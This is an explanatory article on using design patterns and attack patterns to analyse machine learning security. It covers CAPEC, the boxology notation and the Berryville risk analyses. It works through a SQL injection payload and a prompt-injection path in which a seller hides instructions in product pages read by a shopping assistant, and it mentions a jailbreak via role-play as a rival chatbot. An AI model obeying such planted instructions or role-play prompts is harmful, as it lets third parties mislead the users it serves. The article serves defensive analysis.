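# Design patterns and attack patterns in the security analysis of machine learning systems

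## What design patterns and attack patterns are

A design pattern is a reusable description of a recurring problem in building systems and a structure that solves it. An attack pattern is a reusable description of how a class of attacks works, including the attacker's goal, the conditions the attack needs, its usual steps and its consequences. Programmers adopted design patterns in the 1990s, and security specialists adopted attack patterns in the early 2000s. Researchers have since applied both ideas to machine learning, in which a program derives its behaviour from data instead of from rules a programmer wrote. They have drawn learning systems as standard diagrams in a notation called "boxology" and collected attacks on these systems in catalogues such as MITRE ATLAS.

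Patterns appeal to security analysts mainly because they save effort. People build learning systems in too many ways for anyone to study each one from scratch. If a weakness in one system comes from a structure that many systems share, finding it is a reason to check the others. How much effort this saves depends on whether the weaknesses do come from the shared structure, which is not obvious in advance for machine learning.

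### From buildings to software

The idea of a design pattern began in architecture. In the 1960s and 1970s Christopher Alexander developed a way of writing down solutions to problems that recur in buildings, and he and several colleagues published a large collection of them as *A Pattern Language* (1977). One pattern is to place each room where it can get daylight from at least two sides, because people tend to avoid rooms with windows on only one side. The pattern leaves the size of the windows and the material of the walls open, so an architect could follow it in a cottage and a school and produce very different rooms.

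Erich Gamma, Richard Helm, Ralph Johnson and John Vlissides popularized the idea among programmers with their book *Design Patterns* (1994). Each of their patterns has a name, a context in which it applies, a problem, a solution and consequences. In their iterator pattern, for example, the context is a program that holds a collection of items, such as a list of customers. The problem is that other parts of the program need to go through the items one by one, and if they rely on how the collection stores the items, they can break when the storage changes. The solution is a small separate component that returns the next item on request. The consequences are that programmers can change the storage without changing the rest of the program, but they have one more component to maintain.

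A design pattern has to fit many situations, so it leaves most of the finished program undecided. As Barnum and Sethi (2007) point out in *Attack Patterns as a Knowledge Resource for Building Secure Software*, a programmer cannot turn it directly into code.

### Attack patterns and the CAPEC catalogue

Andrew Moore, Robert Ellison and Richard Linger introduced the attack pattern in a 2001 report, *Attack Modeling for Information Security and Survivability*. They defined it as "a generic representation of a deliberate, malicious attack that commonly occurs in specific contexts" (quoted in Adebiyi and Imafidon, *Using Neural Network to Propose Solutions to Threats in Attack Patterns*, 2013). Each pattern consisted of the attacker's overall goal, a list of preconditions, the steps of the attack, and the postconditions that hold once the attack has succeeded. Greg Hoglund and Gary McGraw brought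 the idea to the wider software industry with *Exploiting Software* (2004), which contained 48 patterns.

The argument for writing attacks down in this form is that a developer has to close every relevant hole, while an attacker may need only one. Barnum and Sethi add that attackers had spent decades learning how to exploit software and that most developers had learned little about it, partly because security people feared that teaching the subject would create more attackers. They also repeat Hoglund and McGraw's claim that the techniques for exploiting software are few and fairly specific. Attack patterns depend on this claim, because a collection of old attacks would be of little use if every attack were new.

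Early collections were hard to combine because different groups used different definitions and formats, and no independent body gathered the results. The US Department of Homeland Security therefore set up the Common Attack Pattern Enumeration and Classification (CAPEC), a public catalogue first released in 2007, according to *About CAPEC* by MITRE, the American non-profit organisation that publishes it. In the same year, Barnum and Sethi proposed a standard format with eleven fields. It keeps the four parts from 2001 in substance and adds, among other things, the skill and resources the attacker needs, the technical context, and ways to prevent the attack or limit its damage.

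The catalogue has grown slowly in recent years. MITRE's *News & Events* (2020) reported a total of 527 patterns in December 2020, and MITRE's *CAPEC List Version 3.9* has 559. The entries lie at several levels of generality, so the totals depend on how finely the compilers divide the attacks and are not counts of separate ways to attack software. A "meta" pattern describes a broad approach without tying it to a technology, a "standard" pattern is a specific type of that approach, and a "detailed" pattern usually concerns one technique against one technology.

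### SQL injection as an attack pattern

SQL is the language in which programs put questions to a database. Suppose that an online shop has a box where customers type their surname to see their orders. When a customer types Smith, the shop's program pastes the name into a query and sends this to the database:

`SELECT * FROM orders WHERE surname = 'Smith'`

*CAPEC-66* is the entry in MITRE's catalogue for the attack on programs of this kind. The attacker wants to make the database do something the shop did not intend, such as return or alter other people's records. The attack has two preconditions: the application uses SQL queries to store, retrieve or change data, and it puts some user input into those queries without proper checks. The attacker needs basic knowledge of SQL but no special equipment.

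The general course starts with a survey of the application, to find the places where it accepts input. The attacker then types characters that have a special meaning in SQL, such as a single quotation mark, and watches for signs that the query has broken. An error message is useful here, since it often gives away what the query looks like. From that the attacker guesses at the rest of the query, and adds pieces of logic until it does what they want. In the shop's surname box, the text `' OR 1=1; --` would produce:

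`SELECT * FROM orders WHERE surname = '' OR 1=1; --'`

The quotation mark ends the surname early, the condition 1=1 is true for every row, and the two hyphens make the database ignore whatever follows. The database therefore returns every customer's orders. In other applications, the same method can let the attacker change data, run commands or gain privileges.

MITRE describes the underlying fault in a companion list, the Common Weakness Enumeration. The program builds a command from outside text without neutralising the special characters, so the database can treat data as SQL. The usual remedy is a parameterised query, in which the program sends the command and the surname separately and the database never reads the surname as part of the command. In prompt injection, a language model follows instructions that someone has planted in the material it reads. This has no equally simple remedy,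 because language models receive instructions and data in one stream of text.

### The stages of a learning system

In the online shop example, the flaw was in a line of code that a programmer wrote. A machine learning system also gets much of its behaviour from data, which gives an attacker more places to interfere.

To build a spam filter, a small email provider first collects messages that its users have marked as spam or as wanted. A training program then adjusts a model until its verdicts on these messages mostly match the users' marks. The resulting model is a file of numbers or rules. Once it is in use, each new message is an input and each verdict is an output. If users correct wrong verdicts and the provider trains on the corrections, the outputs also affect the next round of training data.

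In a poisoning attack, the attacker changes the training data, or the model during training, so that the trained model misbehaves. In an evasion attack, the attacker changes only an input so that the model gives a wrong output, as when a spammer rewords an advertisement to get it past a spam filter. An attacker who can only send messages to the filter and see its verdicts may still be able to reconstruct the model, which is called model extraction, or work out whether a given message was in the training data, which is called membership inference.

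These stages are the same whichever method the provider picks. The filter might use a decision tree, which sorts messages by a series of simple questions, or a support vector machine, which is trained to find the boundary that separates spam from other mail by the widest margin. It might also use a neural network, which passes numbers through layers of weighted sums.

Engineers have written design patterns for systems of this sort too. *Design Patterns for AI-based Systems* (Heiland, Hauser and Bogner, 2023) collects 70 patterns from 51 sources, which include academic papers and practitioners' books and web pages. Of these patterns, 36 were established software patterns adapted to AI and 34 were new. Nine patterns, all new, concern security and safety. One of the nine puts a model inside rule-based safeguards. The problem is that nobody can guarantee that a model's predictions are correct,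 and they may be wrong by accident or because of an attack. The solution is a set of fixed rules that decide what to do with each prediction. The consequence is less harm from errors but a more complicated system. The email provider could apply this pattern with a rule that the filter never blocks a sender in the recipient's address book.

The figure of 70 needs some caution because a design pattern is supposed to record a recurring solution, yet 42 of the 70 appeared in only one source. Another concern is that 37 came solely from material without peer review. Heiland and colleagues required only a name, a motivation and a solution to admit a pattern. Their security and safety group also includes "ethics credentials", which developers use to prove that a system meets ethical requirements and which have little to do with attackers. An earlier review by Washizaki and colleagues, who searched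 in August 2019, settled on 15 patterns. But it covered only machine learning and discarded more than half of its 33 candidates on quality grounds, so the rise from 15 to 70 is a poor measure of how fast the field grew. Heiland and colleagues' sources date from 2008 to 2022, so their review predates most products built on large language models.

### Weakness, vulnerability, threat model and risk

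Security writers use these four words loosely, and it helps to keep them apart. The spam filter can illustrate all of them.

A weakness is a property shared by a class of systems that can make them attackable. For example, anybody with an account can influence a filter that learns from users' marks. A vulnerability is a weakness that an attacker can exploit in a particular system. If our provider gives out free accounts and doesn't limit how many messages each account may mark, its filter is vulnerable. If another provider counts marks only from long-standing customers, its filter has the same weakness but perhaps no vulnerability.

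A threat model describes who the attacker is, what they want, what they know and what they can reach. Here the attacker might be a shop that wants a competitor's newsletter to land in the spam folder. The shop knows that the filter learns from how users mark their mail, and it can open hundreds of accounts, but it cannot see the model or get into the provider's servers.

Risk is how likely a harm is, combined with how bad it would be, for a particular system in use. If the provider sees a 5% chance of such an attack in a year and expects it to cost £40,000 in lost customers (both figures are invented), multiplying them gives an expected loss of £2,000 a year. A hospital with the same filter and vulnerability could face a much greater risk, because test results might end up in its spam folder.

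MITRE's catalogue rates both the likelihood and the typical severity of SQL injection as "High". The ratings describe the attack in general, but an organisation that uses parameterised queries throughout is at little risk from it.

### The inference from shared structure

Analysts can use patterns to infer the weaknesses of a system they have not tested. If an attack succeeds against system A because of a weakness caused by A's structure, and system B has the same structure, then B probably has the same weakness and should be tested for it.

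The most doubtful claim is that the weakness comes from the structure. In the spam filter, the problem with false marks arises where the provider collects its data. Replacing the decision tree with a neural network would not remove it, although the number of false marks an attacker needs might change. A spammer might also get past the same filter by adding one odd word, because this particular tree checks for that word early on. A neural network trained on the same messages may give the word hardly any weight, so we can learn little about other filters from this attack, unlike the first.

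An attack on one system may fail on another with the same design pattern if the weakness it exploits comes from a detail the pattern leaves out. For example, two online shops can have the same diagram, in which a surname box leads to a program that queries a database. One shop pastes the surname into the query, while the other uses a parameterised query. An attack on the first shop is a good reason to check the second, but it would be wrong to conclude that the second is open to the same attack.

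Details can also make a system less safe than it looks. Barnum and Sethi describe a developer who protects data with strong encryption and then stores the key in the application itself, where an attacker can read it. A diagram would show the data as safely encrypted. MITRE likewise warns that stored procedures, which are prewritten queries kept in the database, do not prevent SQL injection if the program still assembles the final query from user input. Such mistakes seem more serious than false alarms, which take time to check, because false reassurance may mean that nobody checks at all.

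Adding more detail to the patterns would help only up to a point. People who compile attack patterns deliberately leave out specifics that would let unskilled attackers automate an attack. A more detailed pattern also fits fewer systems. In Hoglund and McGraw's pattern "Make the Client Invisible", the attacker bypasses the program on the user's machine and talks to the server directly. The pattern's only stated prerequisite is a division between client and server, which a huge number of applications have. To tell whether a particular application is in danger, an analyst has to find out how far its server trusts what the client sends.

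An analyst can trace a SQL injection vulnerability to its design by reading the code that builds the query. A trained model seldom contains a line that can be identified as the fault, so the evidence comes largely from experiments in which researchers try the same attack on systems that use different methods. If the attack succeeds against several of them, that supports the inference that the structure they share causes the weakness. The evidence is much stronger if the researchers can also explain why the attack works, because the systems may have other things in common, such as their training data.

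## The boxology: drawing AI methods as standard diagrams

The boxology is a notation that represents an AI system as a few labelled shapes joined by arrows. It gives analysts the common way of drawing systems that they need before they can look for ones with the same structure. Frank van Harmelen and Annette ten Teije introduced it in *A Boxology of Design Patterns for Hybrid Learning and Reasoning Systems* (2019). They wanted to organise research on hybrid systems, which combine machine learning with reasoning from explicit facts and rules. Several research communities were building such systems but describing them in different vocabularies, which made them hard to compare.

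The notation was not meant for security work. Van Harmelen and ten Teije mention adversarial attacks only once, in a list of general weaknesses of learning systems.

### How the notation developed

In the 2019 version, ovals stand for computations and boxes for what goes into and comes out of them. An oval marked "ML" learns something general from examples. An oval marked "KR", for knowledge representation, draws specific conclusions from general statements. A box marked "data" holds raw material such as images or numbers, while a box marked "sym" holds symbolic structures such as logical formulas. The Go-playing program AlphaGo then looks like this:

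`data → ML → sym → KR → sym`

The learned part evaluates board positions, and a conventional search uses the evaluations to choose a move.

This version has no shape for a trained model, which is awkward for a security analyst. A single "data" box may have to stand for both the training examples, where poisoning happens, and the inputs in later use, where evasion happens. Van Bekkum, de Boer and colleagues (2021), in *Modular Design Patterns for Hybrid Learning and Reasoning Systems*, separated the two stages and gave the notation four shapes:

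- Rectangles are instances, such as a photograph, a text or a label.
- Hexagons are models. A model can be statistical, such as a neural network, or semantic, such as a set of rules.
- Ovals are processes, which generate a model, transform something into another form, or infer a conclusion.
- Triangles are actors, meaning people, software agents or robots.

Instances are either data or symbols. A symbol must stand for something in the world and combine with other symbols according to rules, so the word "knife" is a symbol and a photograph of a knife is data. Designers can make the labels as specific as they like, so `model:stat` means any statistical model and `model:stat:NN` means a neural network.

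The smallest diagrams in the 2021 version are eight elementary patterns with one process each. Pattern 1a shows a model being trained on data, 1b shows one being trained on symbols, and 1c shows a person building a model by hand. Pattern 1d shows one kind of instance being turned into another, for example symbols into text. In pattern 2a a statistical model takes in data and produces a symbol, and in 2b a semantic model takes in symbols and produces more symbols. Patterns 2c and 2d cover further operations on models.

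Two patterns fit together where the output of one is an input of the other. Pattern 1a ends with a model and pattern 2a needs one, so joining them at the model gives a larger pattern, 3a:

`data (examples) → train → model`

`model + data (new item) → deduce → symbol`

Van Bekkum and colleagues describe the use of a neural network as deduction because the network is general and its conclusion concerns a single case. They define machine learning systems as those that follow pattern 3a, and they put decision trees and deep neural networks under the same training pattern. The diagram of a spam filter therefore stays the same if its provider switches between the two.

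The diagrams can also reveal similarities that the methods' inventors overlooked. Semantic loss functions penalise a neural network during training for breaking known rules. Logic Tensor Networks train a network to satisfy a logical theory as far as possible. Van Bekkum and colleagues found that both follow the same pattern and suggested that the techniques are analogous, which the original papers had not mentioned.

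The 2021 patterns made little use of actors. Meyer-Vitali, Mulder and de Boer (2021), in *Modular Design Patterns for Hybrid Actors*, added teams, requests and replies, and a frame that lets the reader zoom in on one actor. In one of their diagrams, an actor asks a team to train models on the members' own data. The request contains the learning algorithm as code, and the members send back partial models for someone to merge. This avoids collecting all the data in one place, but a dishonest member could return a poisoned model, and the members run someone else's code. Meyer-Vitali and colleagues don't discuss such attacks. They remark that team members can influence one another's models of the world and goals, "not without consent, of course", an assumption a security analyst would want to check.

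Large language models required another addition because they produce text, which counts as data, and the 2021 patterns only let a model infer symbols or other models. In *Design Patterns for Large Language Model Based Neuro-Symbolic Systems*, De Boer, Smit and colleagues (2025) therefore introduced pattern 2e, in which a generative model takes in data and produces new data. Combining it with the training pattern 1a gives pattern 3c. They write that the boxology can now represent such processing for the first time, but this seems too strong because van Harmelen and ten Teije had already drawn the typical learning system as `data → ML → data`, though without a separate model.

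The evidence for the boxology so far is mainly that it fits many systems. Van Harmelen and ten Teije checked their patterns against more than 50 papers. *A Boxology-Based Analysis of Design Patterns for Neuro-Symbolic Medical Decision Making Systems* (Ng, ten Teije and van Harmelen, 2025) applied the notation to 68 medical systems and five basic architectures. Neither study tested whether systems with the same diagram fail in the same way. A pattern as broad as 3a also fits easily, since it describes nearly every classifier.

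### A photo checker and a shopping assistant

Suppose an online marketplace forbids the sale of knives and checks sellers' photos with a neural network. The drawing starts with a rectangle for the training photos, `data`. An arrow leads from it to an oval, `generate:train`, and another leads from there to a hexagon, `model:stat:NN`, which completes pattern 1a. The next rectangle represents a seller's newly uploaded photo. Arrows from this rectangle and the hexagon lead to a second oval, `infer:deduce`. A final arrow leads to the rectangle `symbol:label`, which contains "knife" or "no knife".

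Pattern 1a has only one box for the training photos and their labels, so it doesn't show that people had to label the photos. An attacker might be able to change the labels without being able to change the photos.

The marketplace also has an assistant that answers shoppers' questions, such as whether a tent sleeps four, from the product pages that sellers write. It uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program looks up relevant documents and a language model writes an answer based on them. De Boer and colleagues draw such systems with three elementary patterns:

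1. In pattern 2a, the shopper's question goes into a deduction together with a retriever, a model that picks out relevant documents. The result is a selection of product pages.
2. In pattern 1d, a transformation combines the question and the selected pages into a prompt, the text that the language model will read.
3. In pattern 2e, the prompt and the language model go into an inference, and the answer comes out as text.

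None of the three patterns includes training. An analyst who used only these would have no box for the training data of the retriever and the language model, and could easily forget that someone might have poisoned it. A fuller diagram needs pattern 1a twice, once for each model. It also needs a rectangle for the whole collection of product pages, because sellers can edit a page long before anyone asks about it. De Boer and colleagues leave modelling datasets to future versions of the notation.

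### Where outsiders can write and read

As of October 2026, no published work seems to add attacks to the boxology. The marks on the two diagrams here only illustrate how an analyst could do it, and nobody has tested them as a method.

The closest published examples use other kinds of diagram. *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025) places eleven types of attack on a schematic of an AI system, at points that include the training data, the models, the inputs and outputs, and connected external systems. TNO (2023), the Dutch research organisation where several of the boxology's developers have worked, placed five types on a diagram of the phases of a model's life, from data collection to operation. Both diagrams show AI systems in general, so an analyst can use them as checklists but not to compare two designs.

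Security engineers commonly start from data flow diagrams, which show processes, data stores, outside parties and the flows between them. *A set of semantic data flow diagrams and its security analysis* (2023) provides 180 such diagrams in machine-readable form and examines how software could recognise patterns in them and match those patterns to threats. Analysts could treat boxology diagrams similarly.

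An analyst can follow the arrows to trace what an outsider's access to a box puts at risk. An outsider who can write to a box may change everything downstream of it, and one who can read a box may learn some information about everything upstream.

In the photo checker's diagram, arrows run from the training photos through the model to every future label, but from a newly uploaded photo only to that photo's label. Altering the training photos (poisoning) can therefore affect the labels on other people's photos, while altering an uploaded photo (evasion) affects only its own label. The arrows also show that each label depends on the model and the training photos, so a seller who sees enough labels may be able to copy the model (model extraction) or infer whether a particular photo was used in training (membership inference).

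The table applies this to both systems. It leaves out the ovals, on the assumption that they run on computers outsiders can't get into.

| Element | Photo checker | Shopping assistant | Attacks to consider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Sellers write it, if the marketplace trains on their uploads | Website owners write it, if developers train on public web pages | Poisoning |
| Trained model | A supplier writes it, if the marketplace did not train its own | A supplier writes it, if the marketplace did not train its own | Poisoning |
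| Input | Sellers write photos | Shoppers write questions | Evasion; in the assistant, also prompt injection |
| Output | Sellers read labels | Shoppers read answers | Model extraction, membership inference |
| Document collection | None | Sellers write product pages | Prompt injection; evasion of the retriever |
| Selected pages | None | Shoppers read them, if the assistant cites its sources | Queries that reveal what the collection contains |
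| Prompt | None | Shoppers and sellers each write part of it | Prompt injection |

Both systems have training data, a trained model, an input and an output, and these give an attacker similar openings. An analyst who has thought about poisoning in the photo checker therefore has good reason to ask whether the assistant's training data could be poisoned too, although the methods have little else in common.

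Only the assistant has a document collection, which creates a path that the photo checker lacks. A seller can hide an instruction in a product page. When a shopper asks about the product, the retriever selects the page, the transformation copies its text into the prompt, and the language model may follow the instruction. If it does, the seller has influenced the shopper's answer without touching the training data or typing anything into the assistant. The result could be worse than a wrong label, because the assistant can write any text, including a link to a fraudulent website.

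This difference between the systems shrinks if the marketplace retrains its photo checker on uploaded photos. An arrow then runs from the new photo back to the training data, and a seller's upload can influence later verdicts on other people's photos. The diagram can show this arrow, but not how often the marketplace retrains or whether somebody inspects the photos first. De Boer and colleagues acknowledge that the notation does not yet represent time and repetition adequately.

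### Systems with the same diagram

Whether an attack works can depend on details that the boxes and arrows leave out, as with the two online shops that shared a diagram.

Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle (2026), in *Hybrid AI Patterns*, found three gaps in the notation when they used it to draw thirteen ways of connecting language models with rule engines, programs that derive conclusions from explicit rules. It doesn't show which component controls which. It doesn't show whether a symbol is a proposal or an accepted fact, or when and where the symbol originated. It also can't express how steps repeat over time, for example how many retries the rules allow. Handschuh and colleagues added a dashed arrow for requests, which shows which component triggers which, and short notes beside the boxes. They leave most of the rest to the rules of each program.

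One of the example programs depends on a rule that its diagram doesn't show. A language model reads chat messages and proposes facts to remember about the user. The user writes that English is fine from now on and mentions a Bachelor grade of 5.8. The program's rules allow a chat message to establish a preferred language or a time to call back, but not a grade, so the program accepts the language and rejects the grade. If a developer added grades to the list of permitted facts, users could change their recorded grades by typing new ones, but the diagram would stay the same.

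Access rights can distinguish two shopping assistants in the same way. Suppose a rival marketplace's assistant has an identical diagram but searches only pages written by the marketplace's own staff. A dishonest seller can't plant instructions there without first getting into a staff account. The rival's assistant has the same weakness, but it isn't vulnerable to this seller.

The provenance of the photo checkers' training data, meaning where it came from and who handled it, affects whether sellers can poison it. A marketplace that trains on photos its employees took and labelled uses pattern 3a, and so does one that trains on sellers' uploads, but sellers can poison the data only at the second.

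The training procedure can matter even when the data comes from the same place. One marketplace might add slightly altered, correctly labeled copies of its photos to the training set so that the network learns to cope with alterations. A photo that fools the other marketplace's checker might then fail to fool this one. Some training steps may not appear on the diagram. *Standardizing Knowledge Engineering Practices with a Reference Architecture* (2024) describes the boxology's patterns as still largely in flux, with no specification of how they relate to fine-tuning, in which developers train an existing model further on new data.

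The diagrams also don't show what the attacker knows. O'Reilly's *Attack Patterns for Real-World Systems* explains that the choice of attack depends on the attacker's access to the target and on how much they know about the model and the processing around it. A seller with a copy of the photo checker can test alterations at home, while one who has to upload every attempt may run into a limit or attract attention.

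In all these cases the diagram may raise a false alarm. It can also give false reassurance by omitting something that helps the attacker. Handschuh and colleagues describe a system, built for comparison in a hackathon, in which a language model judged answers and ordinary program code changed some of its verdicts before the rules were applied. If the model was unreachable, the code recorded a "yes". Their main objection is that nobody could reconstruct the decision afterwards. The design was also insecure, because anyone able to knock the model offline could have obtained approvals. Handschuh and colleagues observe that such faulty designs get through design reviews because they resemble sound patterns.

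Whether two systems have the same diagram can depend on who draws them. De Boer and colleagues report that students and engineers who used the notation in class drew the same system in different ways. One analyst might give the assistant's document collection its own box, while another might treat it as part of the retriever and never ask who can edit it.

These gaps are a reason to use the boxology alongside the usual methods of security analysis. According to No Starch Press' *Practical AI Security*, threat modelling typically involves setting the system's boundaries, identifying what needs protection, mapping data flows, and listing possible threats and vulnerabilities. A boxology diagram helps mainly with the data flows, and mostly in the learning part of the system. Meyer-Vitali and colleagues describe the boxology as an extension of other engineering diagrams. An analyst could write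 next to each rectangle who can change it, who can read it and where its contents came from, and next to each training oval who did the training and how. The document collections of the two shopping assistants would then have different notes, "sellers" for one and "staff" for the other.

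## The Berryville analysis: listing risks by component

The Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, a small group of security and machine learning specialists in Virginia, started from a diagram similar to those the boxology uses to compare learning systems, and searched each part of it for risks. Its report, *An Architectural Risk Analysis of Machine Learning Systems* (McGraw, Figueroa and colleagues, 2020), lists 78 risks that the group expected to find in almost any system that learns from data.

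Architectural risk analysis is a method from software security. Analysts examine a system's design for risks that come from how its parts work and fit together, so that designers can address them during development. The analysts pay much less attention to bugs in single lines of code.

### A generic learning system

McGraw and colleagues divide a learning system into nine components. Their diagram is more detailed than the boxology's basic pattern of training and use because it separates raw data from finished datasets and includes model evaluation. Their worked example is the neural network behind Google Translate.

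| Component | In Google's translation system | Risks listed |
|---|---|---|
| Raw data in the world | Google's internal text collections; Google mentions Wikipedia and news sites | 13 |
| Dataset assembly | Pairing sentences in two languages and cutting words into pieces | 8 |
| Datasets | A training set and a test set | 7 |
| Learning algorithm | The design of the network and the way it learns | 11 |
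| Evaluation | Scoring the translations of the test sentences | 7 |
| Inputs | Sentences to translate | 5 |
| Model | The trained network, with millions of learned numbers | 5 |
| Inference algorithm | The service that runs the model for users | 6 |
| Outputs | Translated sentences | 7 |

The Institute began by reviewing the scientific literature. McGraw and colleagues then looked for what could go wrong in each component, and added ten risks that arise between components or in the system as a whole. The risk labels give a total of 78, with 68 for the components and 10 for the whole system, but two entries under the inference algorithm are both numbered 3, so the document describes 79 risks. McGraw and colleagues relied on their own judgement and give no procedure that another team could repeat, and a different group of experts might well have produced a different list.

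### Three risks from component to consequence

Suppose the marketplace's photo checker runs on a supplier's server and sends each label back over the internet. An attacker who intercepts the label can change "knife" to "no knife", and the marketplace's program will publish the listing. McGraw and colleagues call this a direct attack on the output. They think it may be easy to hide, because people who can't tell how a model reaches its answers may use them with little checking. An employee who noticed the knife on sale would probably blame the neural network, since networks do make such mistakes. The attacker doesn't need to know anything about the network, and the same attack would work equally well on a decision tree. McGraw and colleagues list no controls for the output component, but ordinary cryptography can reveal whether someone has altered a message in transit.

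A design can also fail without an attacker. Cameras store metadata with each photo, such as its resolution, and a developer might feed this to an image classifier in the hope of making it more accurate. McGraw and colleagues imagine a classifier for cats and dogs whose dog pictures are all high-resolution stock photos, while most of its cat pictures are Facebook memes. The flaw starts in the raw data, where high-resolution pictures nearly always show dogs. Training then produces a model that relies on resolution to predict the label. If the test pictures come from the same two sources, the evaluation won't reveal the mistake. In use, the classifier may then label a high-resolution picture of a cat as a dog. An attacker could also exploit the flaw by editing the metadata. McGraw and colleagues mention a real classifier that was supposed to tell huskies from wolves but in effect detected snow.

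Parts that work acceptably by themselves can also cause trouble when developers connect them. Suppose the photo checker wrongly reports a knife in 1% of harmless photos, which the marketplace tolerates because the seller can upload another picture. A different team then writes a rule that suspends any seller with three knife reports. An honest seller with 300 photos can expect about three false reports and will more likely than not lose the account, even though the checker's tested error rate is still 1% and the rule works as intended. McGraw and colleagues call this error propagation, in which a model's output enters a larger decision process and other programs may treat a guess as fact. They warn that measuring a model's accuracy in isolation may miss the harm its errors cause in the larger system.

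### Why they start from architecture

Although Gary McGraw had helped to popularise attack patterns with *Exploiting Software*, he and his colleagues chose not to start the Berryville analysis from attacks. They had watched software security go through a phase they call "penetrate and patch", in which hackers found bugs, the press reported them and companies fixed them one by one, while hardly anyone worked on the engineering problems that produced the bugs. McGraw and his colleagues saw attacks on learning systems getting the same kind of press coverage and wanted designers to skip this phase.

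The Berryville analysis includes known attacks, but only after the list of component risks. It describes an attack as a coordinated exploit of a set of risks. It sorts attacks into six categories, according to whether the attacker manipulates the system or extracts information from it, and whether the target is the data, the inputs or the model. The categories include poisoning, evasion and model extraction. The cat and dog classifier and the suspended sellers would not fit into any of them because neither case involved an attack, so an analyst who started from attacks could easily miss both.

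These could be seen as ordinary engineering failures, but McGraw and colleagues argue that they belong in a security analysis because a fragile and unreliable system can't be secure. That seems right for the classifier, whose flaw an attacker could use, but less convincing for some other entries, such as the risk that a system's mistakes will make the public lose trust in machine learning.

Another of McGraw's arguments against relying on known attacks is that surviving them proves little about whether a system can survive new ones. "You cannot pen test your way to security", he told Rik Farrow in an interview for the computing association USENIX. In a pen test, or penetration test, specialists try to break into a system with its owner's permission.

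Starting from components also makes the list largely independent of the learning algorithm. The algorithm is only one of nine components, and McGraw and colleagues consider it far less of a security risk than the data. Most of an analyst's questions about the photo checker would therefore stay the same if the marketplace switched to another algorithm.

McGraw and colleagues go further and claim that the risks of their generic system "will almost certainly apply in any specific ML system". This is too strong, because several entries apply only to systems that keep learning while in use, and others only to systems built on a model that someone else trained. The risks also depend on the method used. The k-nearest-neighbours method classifies a new item by finding the most similar training examples, so it has to keep those examples on the server that does the classifying. McGraw and colleagues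 themselves advise against using it for sensitive medical records.

The Berryville analysis also offers little evidence for the claim. It matches Google's translation system to the nine components but does not work through that system's risks, so the evidence, as with the boxology, is mainly that the diagram fits.

### Language models and the supplier's black box

In January 2024 the Institute published a second analysis, which lists 81 risks of large language models. According to the Institute's *BIML Results*, one of its purposes was to show how analysts can adapt the original 78 risks to a narrower kind of system. We therefore can't tell from the two totals how many risks are new. McGraw's descriptions to Farrow suggest that many of the most important risks are older ones in a more serious form.

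Both analyses, for example, list a risk called encoding integrity, which concerns how data are processed before a model learns from them. In the systems covered by the 2020 analysis, engineers usually decided how to represent the data. A language model builds much of its own representation during training, which makes the result harder for people to check. Both analyses also list poisoned training data. The risk the Institute now calls data debt resembles its earlier concern about untrustworthy sources, but the datasets have become too big for anyone to check.

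The Institute ranks recursive pollution first among the risks of language models. Models produce false statements, people publish them on the web, and developers collect them as training data for the next models. The 2020 list already included such a loop, in which Google Translate learned from web pages it had translated itself. McGraw and colleagues present this as a rumour in one place and as a fact in another. With language models, the loop can run through the whole web, and one company's errors can end up in another company's model.

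Prompt manipulation is the strongest candidate for a new risk. In McGraw's example, a chatbot refuses to talk like a pirate but does so after agreeing to pretend to be Bard, a rival chatbot from Google. The 2020 list covers malicious inputs in general, but it has no entry for prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions. It does include a warning about mixing data with commands, the weakness behind both SQL injection and prompt injection, but the warning is so general that few readers in 2020 could have used it to predict these attacks on chatbots.

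Of the 81 risks, 23 lie inside what the Institute calls the black box, the part of the system that a supplier builds and its customers can't inspect. McGraw said in an interview, Decipher's *Gary McGraw*, that four of the nine generic components had moved into this box. The supplier chooses the training data, splits it and decides when the model is good enough, and the customer accepts the risks of these decisions. A marketplace that rents a language model for its shopping assistant can inspect the product pages and test the retriever, but it can't find out whether the supplier trained the model on poisoned text.

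McGraw says in TechTarget's *Security, bias risks inherent in GenAI black box models* that both open and closed models contain these risks, and that further training does not remove them. The claim about open models is plausible because a developer can publish a model's weights without publishing its training data. For each of the 23 risks, the Institute's analysis suggests how regulators could manage the risk or reveal what is inside the model. McGraw compares the idea to listing the ingredients on a can of food.

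The black box also gives analysts unusually good grounds for applying a finding about one system to another. Two shops that rent the same model share the trained component itself, as well as the diagram that describes their systems. If researchers get one shop's assistant to reveal private text from the model's training data, the other shop should assume that its own assistant can reveal it too, unless its safeguards block that attack.

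### Shostack's review

Adam Shostack, a specialist in threat modelling, reviewed the 2020 analysis in *Threat Model Thursday* on the Shostack + Friends Blog. He called it an important step towards systematic security analysis of learning systems but found the list hard to use.

His main complaint was that the entries overlap. The raw data component has one risk called "data confidentiality" and another called "storage", although insecure storage is an obvious way for confidential data to leak. He was unsure which problems an analyst should look for under each heading. The list also mixes things an attacker might do, things that might go wrong, and effects such as legal trouble. Some names puzzled him too, such as "trustworthiness" for the risk that someone tampers with the data.

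Shostack is right that the entries overlap, and they overlap more than he mentions. Feedback loops appear under raw data, inputs and outputs. The direct attack on the output is hard to tell apart from a system-wide risk called "data integrity", in which an attacker tampers with data travelling to or from a remote component. The list therefore contains fewer than 78 separate dangers. But some repetition is useful when different people look after different components, because the engineer who collects the data may never read the entries on outputs. Shostack thinks that also analysing the flows between components would have made the entries more distinct but the list more repetitive.

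A bigger problem is that the list mixes different kinds of entries, which makes them hard to compare. A legal claim, for example, may result from a leak that the list already includes. An analyst who treats the two as separate risks could count the same harm twice.

Shostack also asked how people should use the list. He contrasted it with STRIDE, a mnemonic for six kinds of threat that engineers can keep in mind while they discuss a design. The Berryville list seemed to him more like a library, "an analysis, rather than an analytic tool". The criticism is fair, although McGraw and colleagues do suggest matching a system to the nine components and considering the risks of each. Shostack suspected that the list would work best for people who already know both machine learning and security, and pointed out that one could test this. Neither he nor the Institute reports such a test in these publications.

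Two of his criticisms came from misreadings. He first complained that the top ten risks were not linked to the long list, then found the links and apologised. He also counted the ten system-wide risks separately from the 78, but the labels show that the 78 include them.

### Ranking risks without knowing the system

The 2020 analysis lists ten top risks, starting with altered inputs, poisoned data, and the manipulation of systems that keep learning while in use. McGraw and colleagues give no scores and no rule for the order. Because they weren't analyzing a particular system, they could hardly have estimated how likely or severe each harm would be.

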